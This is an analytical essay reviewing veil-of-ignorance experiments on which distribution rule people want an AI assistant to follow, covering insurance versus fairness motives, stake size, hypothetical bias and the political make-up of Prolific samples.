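The veil effect remained in study 4 (odds ratio 4.5), where participants knew their partners were bots. This surprised Weidinger and colleagues, but the insurance explanation predicts it, because a selfish person has no reason to care whether the other fields belong to people or bots.

Participants in study 4 still talked about fairness, and this predicted their choices better than their attitudes to risk did (29.8% of the variation against 8.9%). It is unclear whom they were being fair to. They may have followed a habit of sharing without considering who would benefit. Or they may have treated the game as a stand-in for real situations and chosen the rule they would want for an AI that helped real people.

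Some mentions of fairness seem to have been about other people. Among participants behind the veil, the odds of mentioning fairness were 1.7 times as high in study 2, where participants believed their partners were human, as in study 4 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.6). Within study 4, the veil's effect on mentions of fairness was not quite significant (*P* = .06).

Study 4 was too small to show whether concern for real people adds to the veil effect. Its odds ratio was about 1.7 times the one in study 2, but the 95% interval for that comparison runs from roughly 0.4 to 7, so the veil effect could have been less than half as large with bots, or several times larger. The experienced participants in the other studies may also have suspected that their partners weren't real.

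Study 4 shows that the veil can change people's choices even when they don't believe they are helping other humans. This weakens the case that fairness explains the effect, at least if fairness means concern for the other members of the group.

### Taking the other person away

Hörisch's experiment (final paper published as Schildberg-Hörisch 2010) separates the motives better because one version of it has no other player, not even a bot. In the experiment, 167 students in Mannheim played a game with two roles. One role starts with €12 and the other with nothing. The first can transfer money to the second, but half of the transfer is lost, so transferring €8 leaves each with €4.

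Behind the veil, students chose the transfer before learning which role they had. In the lottery version, they faced the same two outcomes with the same odds, but nobody held the other role or received its money. A selfish person should therefore choose the same transfer in both versions. In a third version, students knew from the start that they had the €12.

| Version | Average transfer, all | Women | Men |
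|---|---|---|---|
| Knows they have the €12 | €1.61 | €2.37 | €0.76 |
| Lottery with no other player | €3.07 | €3.69 | €2.72 |
| Veil with another player | €3.48 | €5.00 | €2.81 |

The average transfer in the lottery was almost 90% of the average behind the veil, so insurance could account for most of what students transferred behind it. The difference was not significant in the whole sample (*p* = .20), but it was when Hörisch compared the two decisions of the 131 students who had made both (*p* = .037).

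She concluded that men mostly wanted insurance and that women also cared about equality for its own sake. Women transferred significantly more behind the veil than in the lottery, but men did not. However, only 40 women chose behind the veil, and the test of whether the other player mattered more to women than to men narrowly missed significance (*p* = .053).

The averages also combine people who responded in opposite directions. Of the 131 students, 35% transferred more behind the veil than in the lottery, 44% transferred the same amount and 21% transferred less. Those who transferred less may also have cared about the other player, but wanted the largest combined total for the two of them. Concern for others can lead people to choose maximization as well as the prioritarian principle.

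Only 18 of the 131 students (14%) chose €4 each behind the veil, as Rawls's principle would require. Of those 18, 14 had not bought full protection in the lottery, so insurance alone can't explain their choice. Insurance may explain why many people move partway toward equality, while the few who choose full equality mostly do so because they value equality itself.

*Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance* (Frignani and Ponti, 2012) concluded that risk aversion alone can explain choices behind the veil. According to the 2011 working paper, 192 students in Alicante each made 24 choices among pairs of payments. Some chose behind a veil, where their choices also affected another student's pay, while others faced the same payments as a private lottery. Students would give up an estimated 0.347 units of average payment behind the veil, and 0.316 in the lottery, to reduce the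 payments' standard deviation (a measure of spread) by one unit.

That difference was not significant, but judging by the standard errors, it could be anywhere from slightly negative to a fifth of the veil figure. So the two experiments agree fairly well. In both, the lottery figure is about nine-tenths of the veil figure, which leaves room for concern for others to play a modest role.

Insurance can explain most of what people choose in these experiments and still be too weak to produce a prioritarian majority in the harvesting game. The average transfer in Hörisch's lottery is what someone with an *r* of about 0.4 would choose, and Frignani and Ponti's lottery figure is 0.316. Someone with either value would pick maximization in the invented example at the start of this section, because the prioritarian principle lowers the average harvest by about 0.44 trees for each tree by which it reduces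 the standard deviation. But the typical respondent in the study by Carlsson and colleagues would choose the prioritarian principle. Without the real harvests from the AI assistance studies, we can't tell whether selfish caution would have been enough to produce a prioritarian majority.

### People with nothing to insure

Another way to remove the insurance motive is to ask people who have no stake in the outcome. In *Whose Impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) had groups of students in Germany divide a sum of money among three people who had started with unequal amounts. Some students, the veiled stakeholders, were among the three but did not know which starting amount was theirs. Others, the detached observers, received a fixed payment whatever they decided.

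In the 2010 working paper, the observers left all three people with the same final amount in 68% of their decisions, compared with 57% for the veiled stakeholders. The outcome didn't affect the observers, so they didn't need insurance and must have had another reason to want equality. Self-interest seems to have made some stakeholders less egalitarian, because those who liked risk could give more to the best-off position and hope it was theirs.

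But dividing the sum equally in this experiment did not reduce the total, which was fixed. An observer who divides a fixed sum equally might still object to an AI that gives up a lot of trees to help two sparse fields. Aguiar and colleagues also mention an experiment by Traub and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, in which outside umpires disliked inequality much less than people who imagined receiving one of the incomes themselves.

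Students who described themselves as less willing to take risks chose more equal outcomes behind the veil. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant such relationship among detached observers, and concluded that risk attitudes affect only people with a stake. Their evidence for this difference is weak, because the estimated relationship was 0.169 for stakeholders and 0.114 for observers, and with only 42 observers the second estimate is too imprecise to show that the two differ.

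Maggian reports another redistribution experiment in which the veil reduced selfish choices even after accounting for people's beliefs and attitudes to risk. This is evidence that insurance isn't the whole explanation. But concern for fairness and dislike of inequality mostly affected the choices of impartial spectators, who had no money at stake.

### Being careful with other people's lives

Someone can also want insurance on behalf of other people. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for this. It surveyed 300 people in the UK about gambles with life satisfaction, the 0-to-10 rating people give of how satisfied they are with their lives.

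Participants first read about five imaginary people, ranging from someone who loved their job, family and sports to someone too ill to work or visit friends. They then imagined having a medical condition and chose between a guaranteed outcome and a treatment that could leave them better or worse off. The survey lowered the chance of the bad outcome step by step until participants accepted the treatment.

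Next, they imagined being a policymaker. One policy gave everyone the same life satisfaction, and the other made some people better off and others worse off. The instructions said that the policy would affect the participants too, but that they didn't yet know whether they would gain or lose. For a purely selfish person, this is the same gamble as the medical one.

Most people were more careful as policymakers than when choosing their own treatment. In gambles that did not involve death, the median respondent choosing their own treatment refused a one-in-two chance of the worse outcome but accepted one in five. When choosing a policy, the median respondent refused one in five but accepted one in ten. Overall, 79% were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to inequality. Cooper and colleagues write that 73% disliked inequality more than personal risk, though their table heading suggests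 that this figure includes people who disliked both equally.

Personal caution still mattered, as people who were more cautious about their own treatment were also more averse to inequality (a correlation of 0.62). The results suggest that motives are mixed, and that people start from their own attitude to risk and become more cautious when others are involved.

The comparison isn't as clean as Hörisch's, since a medical treatment differs from a public policy in more ways than the number of people affected. The medical questions also always came first, so people may have become more cautious as the survey went on. Nobody's life satisfaction was actually at stake. In *Most people would sacrifice some life satisfaction*, Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga describe the finding as people being more cautious with others' lives than with their own. This fits the data better than a preference for equality,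 because a policymaker who doesn't mind inequality might still hesitate to gamble with somebody else's life.

Buchak bases her argument for giving priority to the worse off on this kind of caution. Weithman (2025) sets out the argument and then criticizes it in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, when we choose for somebody whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. People behind the veil impose risks on everyone, so they should choose cautiously for everyone.

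She measures caution by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. One of her examples squares the chance. Under the prioritarian principle in the invented example, a person is sure of 20 trees, and has a 3/4 chance of at least 10 more, a 1/2 chance of another 10 beyond that, and a 1/4 chance of a final 20. The value is

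20 + (3/4)² × 10 + (1/2)² × 10 + (1/4)² × 20 ≈ 29.4

The same calculation for maximization gives 27.5, so this person chooses the prioritarian principle. Squaring the chances amounts to giving the four harvests weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, from smallest to largest. These weights depend on probabilities, not on wealth, so they are the same for small and large sums, and Rabin's argument about wealth doesn't apply to them.

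### Do people behind the veil know the odds?

All of these calculations need probabilities. Buchak uses Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. Weithman argues that this assumption fails for Rawls's question of how a society's basic institutions should distribute rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

To work out their chances, people would need to know which social positions each principle would create and how many people would hold each one. Under a principle of maximizing average utility, for example, that depends on the wages needed to fill the necessary jobs, how people value work and leisure, and how much they envy each other. Weithman doubts that anyone could know all this in advance, though he admits he can't prove it.

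Buchak replies by asking us to imagine discovering that a certain kind of society always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two other classes. Knowing those figures wouldn't help anyone behind the veil to favour themselves, so she sees no good reason to hide them. Weithman answers that any such regularity would hold only under particular cultural, economic and technological conditions. In his view, the fundamental principles of justice shouldn't rest on facts like these, even if knowing them wouldn't bias anyone.

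His objection doesn't affect the harvesting game, where one in four is the right probability, but it does mean the game is closer to Harsanyi's and Buchak's veil than to Rawls's. People choosing rules for a real AI system would often be in a position more like the one Weithman describes, because the number of people who end up disadvantaged could depend on the rule itself. For instance, businesses might move to the districts where the AI gave the most help. A selfish voter would then have no reliable way to work out what the insurance was worth, and might want more or less of it than a participant who knew the odds.

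## Would people choose the same if the consequences were real and larger?

A vote on the rules for a real AI system could affect people's income or medical care. In the AI assistance studies, participants could earn at most £1.50 from the trees, and the other people in the group did not exist. People might choose differently if the consequences were real, or if they were larger. Most of the evidence on both points comes from experiments with neither an AI nor a veil. Its relevance depends on whether the participants in those experiments were in a position more like that of people behind the veil or that of people who knew their field.

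### How much was at stake?

Weidinger and colleagues promised participants a bonus that grew with their harvest, but in study 1 they paid everyone the full £1.50 so that nobody would lose money for helping others. For a session of about eleven minutes, the full bonus was worth nearly £8 an hour, which people who take part in online research for small sums probably notice. The video game sessions in study 3 lasted almost twice as long, so the same bonus would have been worth about £4.35 an hour.

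Only part of the bonus depended on which principle a participant chose. We can roughly estimate how much from the invented harvests in the insurance example. If 90 trees earn the full £1.50, each tree is worth about 1.7p.

| Participant's position | Bonus under the prioritarian principle | Bonus under the maximization principle | Effect of choosing the prioritarian principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field 1 (sparsest) | 33p | 17p | Gains 17p |
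| Field 2 | 50p | 33p | Gains 17p |
| Field 3 | 67p | £1.00 | Loses 33p |
| Field 4 (densest) | £1.00 | £1.50 | Loses 50p |
| Behind the veil, on average | 62.5p | 75p | Loses 12.5p |

In this example, even someone who knows they have the densest field gives up little by being generous. People behind the veil can expect to give up less still, because they also have an even chance of ending up better off.

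Weidinger and colleagues call their set-up "incentive-compatible", which means that participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. Everyone received the same bonus, but participants learned this only after making all their choices, so it couldn't have influenced them. If they believed the instructions, they expected their choice to affect their own pay and the pay of three other people.

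### Did participants believe the story?

All the participants had taken part in many earlier studies, and some had probably met fake partners before. They may have doubted that the other people in their group were real, or that they had been chosen at random to decide how the AI would behave. Weidinger and colleagues don't mention asking participants whether they believed either of these things.

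Psychologists argued about a similar problem after *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) had students decide which mice would receive an electric shock that never came. Critics suggested that the deception might have made the students suspicious. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that suspicion depends on how believable an experiment is, and that the students would have been just as sceptical if the shocks had been real. They also reported that excluding the students who were most sure no shock would come didn't change the results. But they accepted that deception can make people more distrustful in later experiments, which is a concern with participants as experienced as those on Prolific.

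Indirect evidence suggests that participants in study 2 believed their partners were real people. Veiled participants mentioned fairness more often in that study than in study 4, where they knew their partners were bots. If everyone in study 2 had already assumed their partners were bots, telling people so in study 4 should have made no difference, unless the two samples differed in some other way.

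How disbelief affected the results depends on what people doubted. Those who doubted only that their partners were real were in the same position as the participants in study 4, where the veil effect remained. Those who doubted the bonus had no financial reason to favour their own field, even if they knew which one it was. Their choices would make the veil effect look smaller than it is by making the two conditions more alike. They could also inflate the share of people behind the veil who chose to help the worst off first, because people who don't expect any money can vote that way without giving anything up.

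### When nothing depends on the answer

People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another when the choice has consequences, a gap researchers call hypothetical bias. To measure it, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave participants £20. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken or stop a painful electric shock to another person. At the end, a random draw could multiply the money they had kept by up to ten.

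The other person was working with the researchers, and the participants watched recordings of earlier shocks. But the participants had met this person, felt a mild sample shock, and mostly believed what they saw. The researchers left out four people who had serious doubts. The remaining 20 kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept some money. Another 26 people read a short description and imagined being in the experiment. They said they would keep an average of £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any money.

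People don't seem to expect this gap. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

However, most of the gap may have come from the short description. FeldmanHall and colleagues put another 15 people through almost the same procedure as the first group, including the meeting and the sample shock, but told them that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who thought everything was real. A test this small could have missed a difference of around £3, but the original gap was £11. People given the short description also answered a single question about spending or keeping the £20, whereas the full procedure split the decision into 20 small ones, and it may be easier to keep a little each time than to keep everything at once.

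In a rough comparison of the AI assistance studies, the veil effect was about as large in the video game of study 3 as in the written version of study 2, so it doesn't seem to depend on the task being abstract. The share of people behind the veil who chose to help the worst off first could still have differed between the two studies.

Participants in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study knew what they would lose by being kind, as does someone who knows they have a dense field. People behind the veil don't know which principle will pay them more. The students in the mouse experiment had no money at stake, so their choices may be a better guide to how people choose behind the veil.

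Bostyn et al. had 192 students make a choice in the laboratory and 83 others read a description of it. Each student in the laboratory saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. A laptop counted down 20 seconds, after which the five mice would supposedly receive a very painful but nonlethal shock. The student could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. Students who read the description were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those in the laboratory.

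In that experiment, people moved toward the greatest total benefit when they thought the consequences were real. This doesn't mean that veiled participants would switch to the maximization principle, because, as in the footbridge dilemma, maximin gives no reason to protect the one instead of the five. The comparison is also rough, since the students who read the description had just answered ten other imaginary dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory a week or two after answering theirs. But the result suggests that hypothetical bias can affect people who have nothing to gain, and that it doesn't always make them look kinder or more impartial than they are.

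Bostyn et al. also reported that students' answers to standard imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice, though they did predict choices in the written version. Critics pointed out that the difference between the two results was not itself significant. Bostyn and Roets agreed that their sample was too small to settle this and called the study "far from conclusive".

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that they had already compared real and imaginary dilemmas. One of their earlier papers, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), describes a game show in which someone could press a button to intervene. People disagreed about whether a player or an audience member had more reason to press it, and the balance of opinion reversed when the researchers staged the show for real.

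Money has a more predictable effect in the dictator game. For *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) recruited 756 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to one of four games, played either for points alone or for up to $1. Dictators gave away 43.8% of their points when the points were worth nothing and 33.2% when they were worth money. In the other three games, where people's earnings also depended on what others did, money made little difference to how generous people were.

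Someone who knows they have a dense field is much like a dictator, because the other players can't reward or punish them. If the harvesting game had been hypothetical, more of these people would probably have voted to help the sparse fields, and the veil effect would have looked smaller. Even a small bonus may therefore help reveal self-interest, if people believe in it. The dictators playing for $1 also gave about as much as those in laboratory experiments, who gave an average of 28.4% across 616 versions of the game. The participants' second choice of principle was openly hypothetical, so it had no bonus to help reveal self-interest.

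### Approving of a rule and buying the product

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protected its passengers.

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, so the results don't show that people abandon their principles once the consequences are real. Participants judged the rule as members of the public and then imagined themselves and their families as passengers. Bruno et al. found a similar shift when participants learned they were the passenger in an imaginary crash.

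The gap between the rule people endorse and the product they buy matters for AI assistants because customers can choose another product. Nobody in the harvesting game could leave the group or pay for a different AI. Suppose a company sold an assistant that gave its time to whichever user was worst off. Many people who would vote for that rule behind a veil might still buy a rival product that worked only for them. The company could end up with mostly disadvantaged customers and little help to share among them.

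A public system that everyone has to use would avoid this problem, though people who lose out could still campaign to change its rules. Veil experiments are therefore more useful for designing a public service than for predicting what people will buy.

### Do larger sums make people more selfish?

Giving away half of £1,000 costs a lot more than giving away half of £1, so people might share a smaller fraction of a larger sum. The best summary of the evidence is *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), a meta-analysis of 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants. It included only experiments with real money, and no newer meta-analysis of stake size seems to have replaced it.

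In the dictator game, people shared slightly less when the sums were larger, by 0.145 standard deviations (95% interval 0.022 to 0.269). In the ultimatum game, where the other person can reject the offer, the difference was close to zero. The dictator game is the better comparison for the known-position condition, because nobody in the harvesting game could reject the participant's choice.

Most of these experiments used only modest sums. In the typical dictator game, the larger sum was $20 and was 4.5 times the smaller one. Larney and colleagues therefore estimated how the difference grows with the gap between the sums:

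difference in standard deviations = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger sum ÷ smaller sum)

This gives about 0.2 when the larger sum is ten times the smaller, and 0.44 when it is a hundred times. In the harvesting game, a hundredfold increase would mean a maximum bonus of £150.

The estimate for a hundredfold increase is uncertain because both comparisons with an increase that large came from Leibbrandt and colleagues and had only 45 people each. The larger sum reduced giving by 1.10 standard deviations in one comparison, but made no clear difference in the second, where people could also take money from the other person. The overall trend across the dictator games was only marginally significant.

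Whether a sum is large depends on what people are used to. Raihani and colleagues studied this online in *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes* (2013). Larney and colleagues calculated that the size of the sum made no difference to people in the United States, but that people in India, where ten dollars buys much more, gave less when the sum was larger. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth* describes an ultimatum game in India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, a little more than the average annual income in the area. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sums were higher, but they had also read a message explaining that the lowest possible offer was the rational one.

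People also seem to judge a sum by comparing it with other sums they have seen. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, ran three experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Each person played for several sums and cooperated more often when the sum was one of the lower ones, whatever its absolute size.

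*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* also found that contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls* were more likely to try to take the whole prize when it was large compared with what it could have been. But the contestants were performing for a television audience, and the researchers couldn't assign prizes at random.

Participants in the AI assistance studies made one choice that they believed would count for payment, so they could not compare it with a choice where helping the worst off meant giving up less. Citizens voting on many rules for a public AI system could make such comparisons. They might vote to help the worst off when they would give up little by doing so, and otherwise vote for their own benefit.

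### Larger sums make people more cautious

None of this applies directly to people behind the veil. They don't know whether they will gain or lose from helping the worst off, so for them a larger bonus also means a larger risk.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) measured how people's caution changes with the size of a gamble. Participants chose between a safe lottery and a risky one ten times. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safe lottery four times and then switches, so any further safe choices indicate caution. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, and in some sessions by 50 or 90. They paid some of these larger prizes in cash and asked people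 to imagine the others.

In Holt and Laury's experiment, people became more cautious as the cash prizes grew, but increasing imaginary prizes made little difference. Other economists objected that everyone had faced the small prizes first, which could have influenced their later choices. Holt and Laury addressed this in a 2005 follow-up by showing each person only one set of prizes.

| Average number of safe choices out of ten | Original prizes | 20 times | 50 times | 90 times |
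|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, real money | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 2002, imaginary money | – | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2005, real money | 5.7 | 6.7 | – | – |
| 2005, imaginary money | 5.6 | 5.7 | – | – |

The table is most reliable for the increase from the original prizes to prizes 20 times as large. Only 19 people faced prizes 50 times the original size, and 18 faced prizes 90 times the original size. Later comparisons of paid and unpaid gambles have given mixed results, so imagined money may not always be such a poor substitute for real money.

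We can convert these choices into *r*, the measure of risk aversion used earlier. In the invented harvesting example, a selfish person chooses the prioritarian principle as insurance if their *r* is above about 0.75. Holt and Laury sorted people into bands of *r*, and 0.75 falls inside one of them, so their results give only a range. With the original prizes, between 4% and 17% of people were cautious enough to choose the principle. When the researchers paid 20 times as much, between 17% and 39% were. With imaginary prizes of that size, the range was 6% to 15%.

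In this example, insurance alone would therefore produce few prioritarian votes when the bonus is tiny and many more when it is larger, though still not a majority. Rabin's argument that the standard theory can't explain caution over pennies also weakens somewhat as the sums grow. The percentages depend on the invented harvests, and a different pattern of trees could make insurance much more or less attractive.

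### What would happen to the veil effect?

The table below combines the two lines of evidence in a rough calculation. It starts from the invented shares used in earlier sections and shows what might happen if the maximum bonus rose twentyfold, from £1.50 to £30.

| Prioritarian choices | Maximum bonus of £1.50 | Maximum bonus of £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Know they have a sparse field | 80% | 87% |
| Know they have a dense field | 20% | 13% |
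| Everyone who knows their position | 50% | 50% |
| Behind the veil | 72% | 79% |
| Odds ratio, veiled against everyone who knows their position | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Odds ratio, veiled against people with dense fields | 10 | 25 |

For people who know their position, the calculation uses Larney and colleagues' formula and assumes that it also describes how often people choose the principle that pays them more. For veiled participants, the calculation assumes that the share who want insurance rises from 17% to 39%, and that the newly cautious people are spread evenly among those who would otherwise have chosen either principle. If the share who want insurance rose only from 4% to 17%, the veiled share would reach 76% instead of 79%.

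In this example, greater selfishness doesn't change the overall share of people who choose the prioritarian principle in the known-position condition. People with dense fields become less likely to choose it, but this is offset by people with sparse fields, who become more likely to choose it because they get more under it. The odds ratio for the whole condition rises only because more people behind the veil want insurance.

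The changes might not cancel out exactly in practice. People with dense fields have more money at stake in the example, and most people with sparse fields already choose the prioritarian principle, so fewer of them are left to switch to it. Both factors would lower the overall share choosing that principle among people who know their position, which would increase the veil effect further.

Larger stakes would also change people's reasons for choosing the prioritarian principle. In the calculation, the share of veiled participants with a purely selfish reason to choose it more than doubles, while the share who choose it rises by only 7 points. A study with a £30 bonus might therefore find a larger majority for helping the worst off, but this would be weaker evidence that people care about fairness, because more of those people would have made the same choice just to protect themselves.

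Experiments support some of this. People become more cautious when real prizes are larger, and dictators in dictator games become slightly less generous. A veil can also affect choices when the money is real, as with the €12 in Hörisch's experiment and a charitable donation in an experiment by Huang and colleagues.

The combined prediction is an inference, however, because none of these researchers varied both the veil and the size of a real payment. To test it, researchers could promise some participants up to £1.50 and others up to £30, then pay them and the real members of their groups according to the harvest. Describing an imaginary fortune would be cheaper, but people might not respond to it as they would to cash. Some participants should also face the same harvests in a lottery with no other players. If the larger bonus increased prioritarian choices by the same amount in the lottery,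 people's wish to insure themselves against a bad outcome would be enough to explain the increase.

Money is also only one way to raise the stakes. Going without medical care harms people in a way that getting 10 trees instead of 20 does not. Someone who accepts an unequal harvest might object strongly to an AI that leaves the sickest patients waiting, even if they knew they were healthy themselves. If many people felt this way, support for helping the worst off first would rise both with and without the veil, and the veil effect could shrink even as the majority in favor grew. Paying larger bonuses for trees wouldn't reveal this, because the worst-off player would still earn a little money and suffer no harm.

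## Do participants' politics, or the make-up of the sample, decide the result?

People who vote for left-wing parties may want an AI to help the worst off for the same reason they want higher benefits for the poor. If the AI assistance studies recruited mostly left-wing voters, a prioritarian majority would be evidence of those voters' preferences rather than of what people in general want behind a veil.

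Weidinger and colleagues reject this explanation. In study 1, participants' positions on a liberal-to-conservative scale explained 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their positions on a left-to-right scale explained 1.0%. Mentions of fairness explained far more. They report that the same patterns held in studies 2 to 5, but give the results for politics in those studies only in an appendix.

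### How small is 2.5%?

These percentages are again values of Nagelkerke's R², which compares two ways of predicting who chose the prioritarian principle. The first gives every veiled participant the same probability, namely the overall share who chose it. The second adjusts that probability for each person's politics. Write *L*₀ for the probability of everyone's actual choices under the first set of predictions, *L*₁ for their probability under the second, and *n* for the number of people. Then

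R² = (1 − (*L*₀ / *L*₁)^(2/*n*)) / (1 − *L*₀^(2/*n*))

This is 0 if knowing people's politics doesn't improve the predictions, and 1 (or 100%) if it makes every prediction certain and correct.

An R² close to zero can go with a difference that a pollster would care about. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 72% of veiled participants choose the prioritarian principle. If 78% of the more liberal half and 66% of the more conservative half chose it, politics would explain about 2.5% of the variation. An R² of 1.0% corresponds to a gap of 7 or 8 points. So the figures are compatible with a modest political divide, but because R² has no sign, the conservatives could equally be the ones who chose the principle more often.

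Study 1 was also too small to measure the gap well. With roughly 105 people behind the veil, the margin of error on the difference between two halves of that group is about 17 points, so the true gap could be nearly 30 points or zero. In study 2 the margin would be about 9 points, so its figure deserves much more weight than the one in the article.

### What a low value can miss

A sample with few conservatives would make politics look less important than it is, because knowing participants' politics would help to predict few of their choices. This would be true even if the political gap were wide, with, for example, 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives choosing the prioritarian principle.

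| Conservatives in the sample | Variation that politics explains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% |

The objection is correct but weaker than it seems, because a shortage of conservatives could shrink a gap this wide to 3% only if the sample had almost none, which is unlikely even on a left-leaning website.

The political questions may be a bigger problem. British participants could have taken "liberal" to mean the Liberal Democrats, or permissive views about drugs and marriage, neither of which is a good guide to views on redistribution. The left-right scale is more familiar, but YouGov found that 22% of Britons don't know where they stand on it. If people's answers had a correlation of 0.7 with their real economic views, those views would explain about twice as much of the variation in choices as the answers do, which would still be only about 5% for the liberal-conservative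 scale.

As with caution, R² can't show the effect of a value that the whole sample shares. People who fill in questionnaires for small sums may be unusually sympathetic to the player with the worst field, whatever party they vote for. Politics would then explain none of the differences in their choices, but the majority would still depend on who signed up.

### Who signs up for Prolific?

Weidinger and colleagues recruited experienced Prolific users in the UK but describe no political quotas. Even if Prolific has no political slant, the sample probably leaned left because of its age and sex. In the AI assistance studies, most participants were women, and the median participant was between 35 and 44. On YouGov's scale from −100 (very left-wing) to +100 (very right-wing), the public averages −3, women −10, people aged 25 to 49 −12, and people over 65 +15.

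Researchers can ask Prolific for a politically balanced sample, but "balanced" can mean different things. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used quotas that Prolific presents as UK-representative, and lists a target of 47.4% for Labour supporters. Labour won about 34% of the vote at the 2024 general election. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes another Prolific sample with party quotas much closer to the election result.

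| Party | 2024 vote, approximately | Quotas with a Labour target of 47.4% | Sample closer to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 34% | 47% | 36% |
| Conservative | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| Reform UK | 14% | 12% | 16% |
| Liberal Democrat | 12% | 9% | 11% |
| Green | 7% | 7% | 13% |

In both samples, about a third of people supported the Conservatives or Reform, compared with 38% of voters. The comparison is loose, since people can support a party without voting, and support changes between elections. Still, it shows that researchers who look for right-wing participants can find enough of them on Prolific.

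Samples without party quotas can lean much further left. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an American study, is the closest parallel to the AI assistance studies because it also required experience. Participants needed at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 97%. Of the 1,725 people recruited, 49.0% were Democrats and 20.1% were Republicans. In the American half of *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, which had party quotas, 31.56% were Democrats and 28.50% were Republicans. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports a similar lean among 331 Germans on Prolific, who placed themselves at 3.8 on average on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

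We can't tell from these samples exactly who took part in the AI assistance studies. Weidinger and McKee deposited their data in May 2022, and Prolific's membership may have changed since. But the participants are unlikely to have matched the British electorate.

### Reweighting the sample

If the sample leaned left, researchers could correct for this by weighting each political group's choices by its share of the national population. In this invented example, half of the sample is on the left, compared with 30% of the public. The last two columns give the share of each group that chooses the prioritarian principle, first if left and right differ a little and then if they differ a lot.

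| | Share of the sample | Share of the public | Narrow divide | Wide divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 30% | 78% | 84% |
| Centre or unsure | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Right | 20% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| **Result in the sample** | | | 72% | 72% |
| **Result after reweighting** | | | 69% | 67% |

Reweighting lowers the majority by 3 points in the narrow case and 5 in the wide case. Politics explains about 3% of the variation in the narrow case and about 14% in the wide case. The figure from study 1 is close to 3%, so the evidence fits the smaller correction better.

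Even an extremely polarized sample would keep its majority after reweighting. If everyone on the left chose the prioritarian principle, along with 60% of the centre and 20% of the right, 72% of the sample would still choose it, and the reweighted share would be 60%. A majority of 55% would be less secure, because reweighting could reduce it to about 50% if the political divide were wide.

Women were overrepresented, at 57.7% of participants compared with about 51% of the population, but this matters even less. If women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the prioritarian principle, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share choosing it by less than 1 point.

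The public data should allow the real calculation. Prolific has done something similar with its own members. Two days before the 2024 election, it asked 3,000 of them how they would vote, then adjusted the answers using votes from 2019. It says the adjusted figures closely matched the election result.

Elections are an easy case for this method, though, because past votes predict future ones so well that adjusting for them removes most of the bias. Political self-placement is a poor predictor of choices in the harvesting game, so adjusting for it would leave most other differences between Prolific's members and the public uncorrected. The method also assumes that a conservative who has completed 200 online studies chooses like one who has completed none. A random sample of the public would be much better evidence than any reweighting.

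### Do left and right disagree about helping the worst off?

The best outside evidence on politics comes from *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2016), an experiment with real money and a broad sample. The participants were 1,002 adults from an American survey panel. Each made a series of decisions about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous American. In some decisions, each dollar they gave up provided the other person with more than a dollar, and in others less.

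The changing price separates two attitudes that a single decision would mix up. When giving becomes expensive, someone who cares about equality spends more of the budget on the other person, to keep the two payments close. Someone who cares about the total spends less, because the money now does more good in their own pocket. Fisman and colleagues captured this with the utility function

*u* = [*α* × (own payment)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × (other's payment)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

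Here *α* is the weight a person puts on themselves, where one half means complete impartiality. A negative *ρ* means they lean toward equality, and a *ρ* between 0 and 1 means they lean toward the larger total.

By this measure, 58.4% leaned toward equality, but only 8.5% equalized the two payments whatever the price. Only two people always maximized the total.

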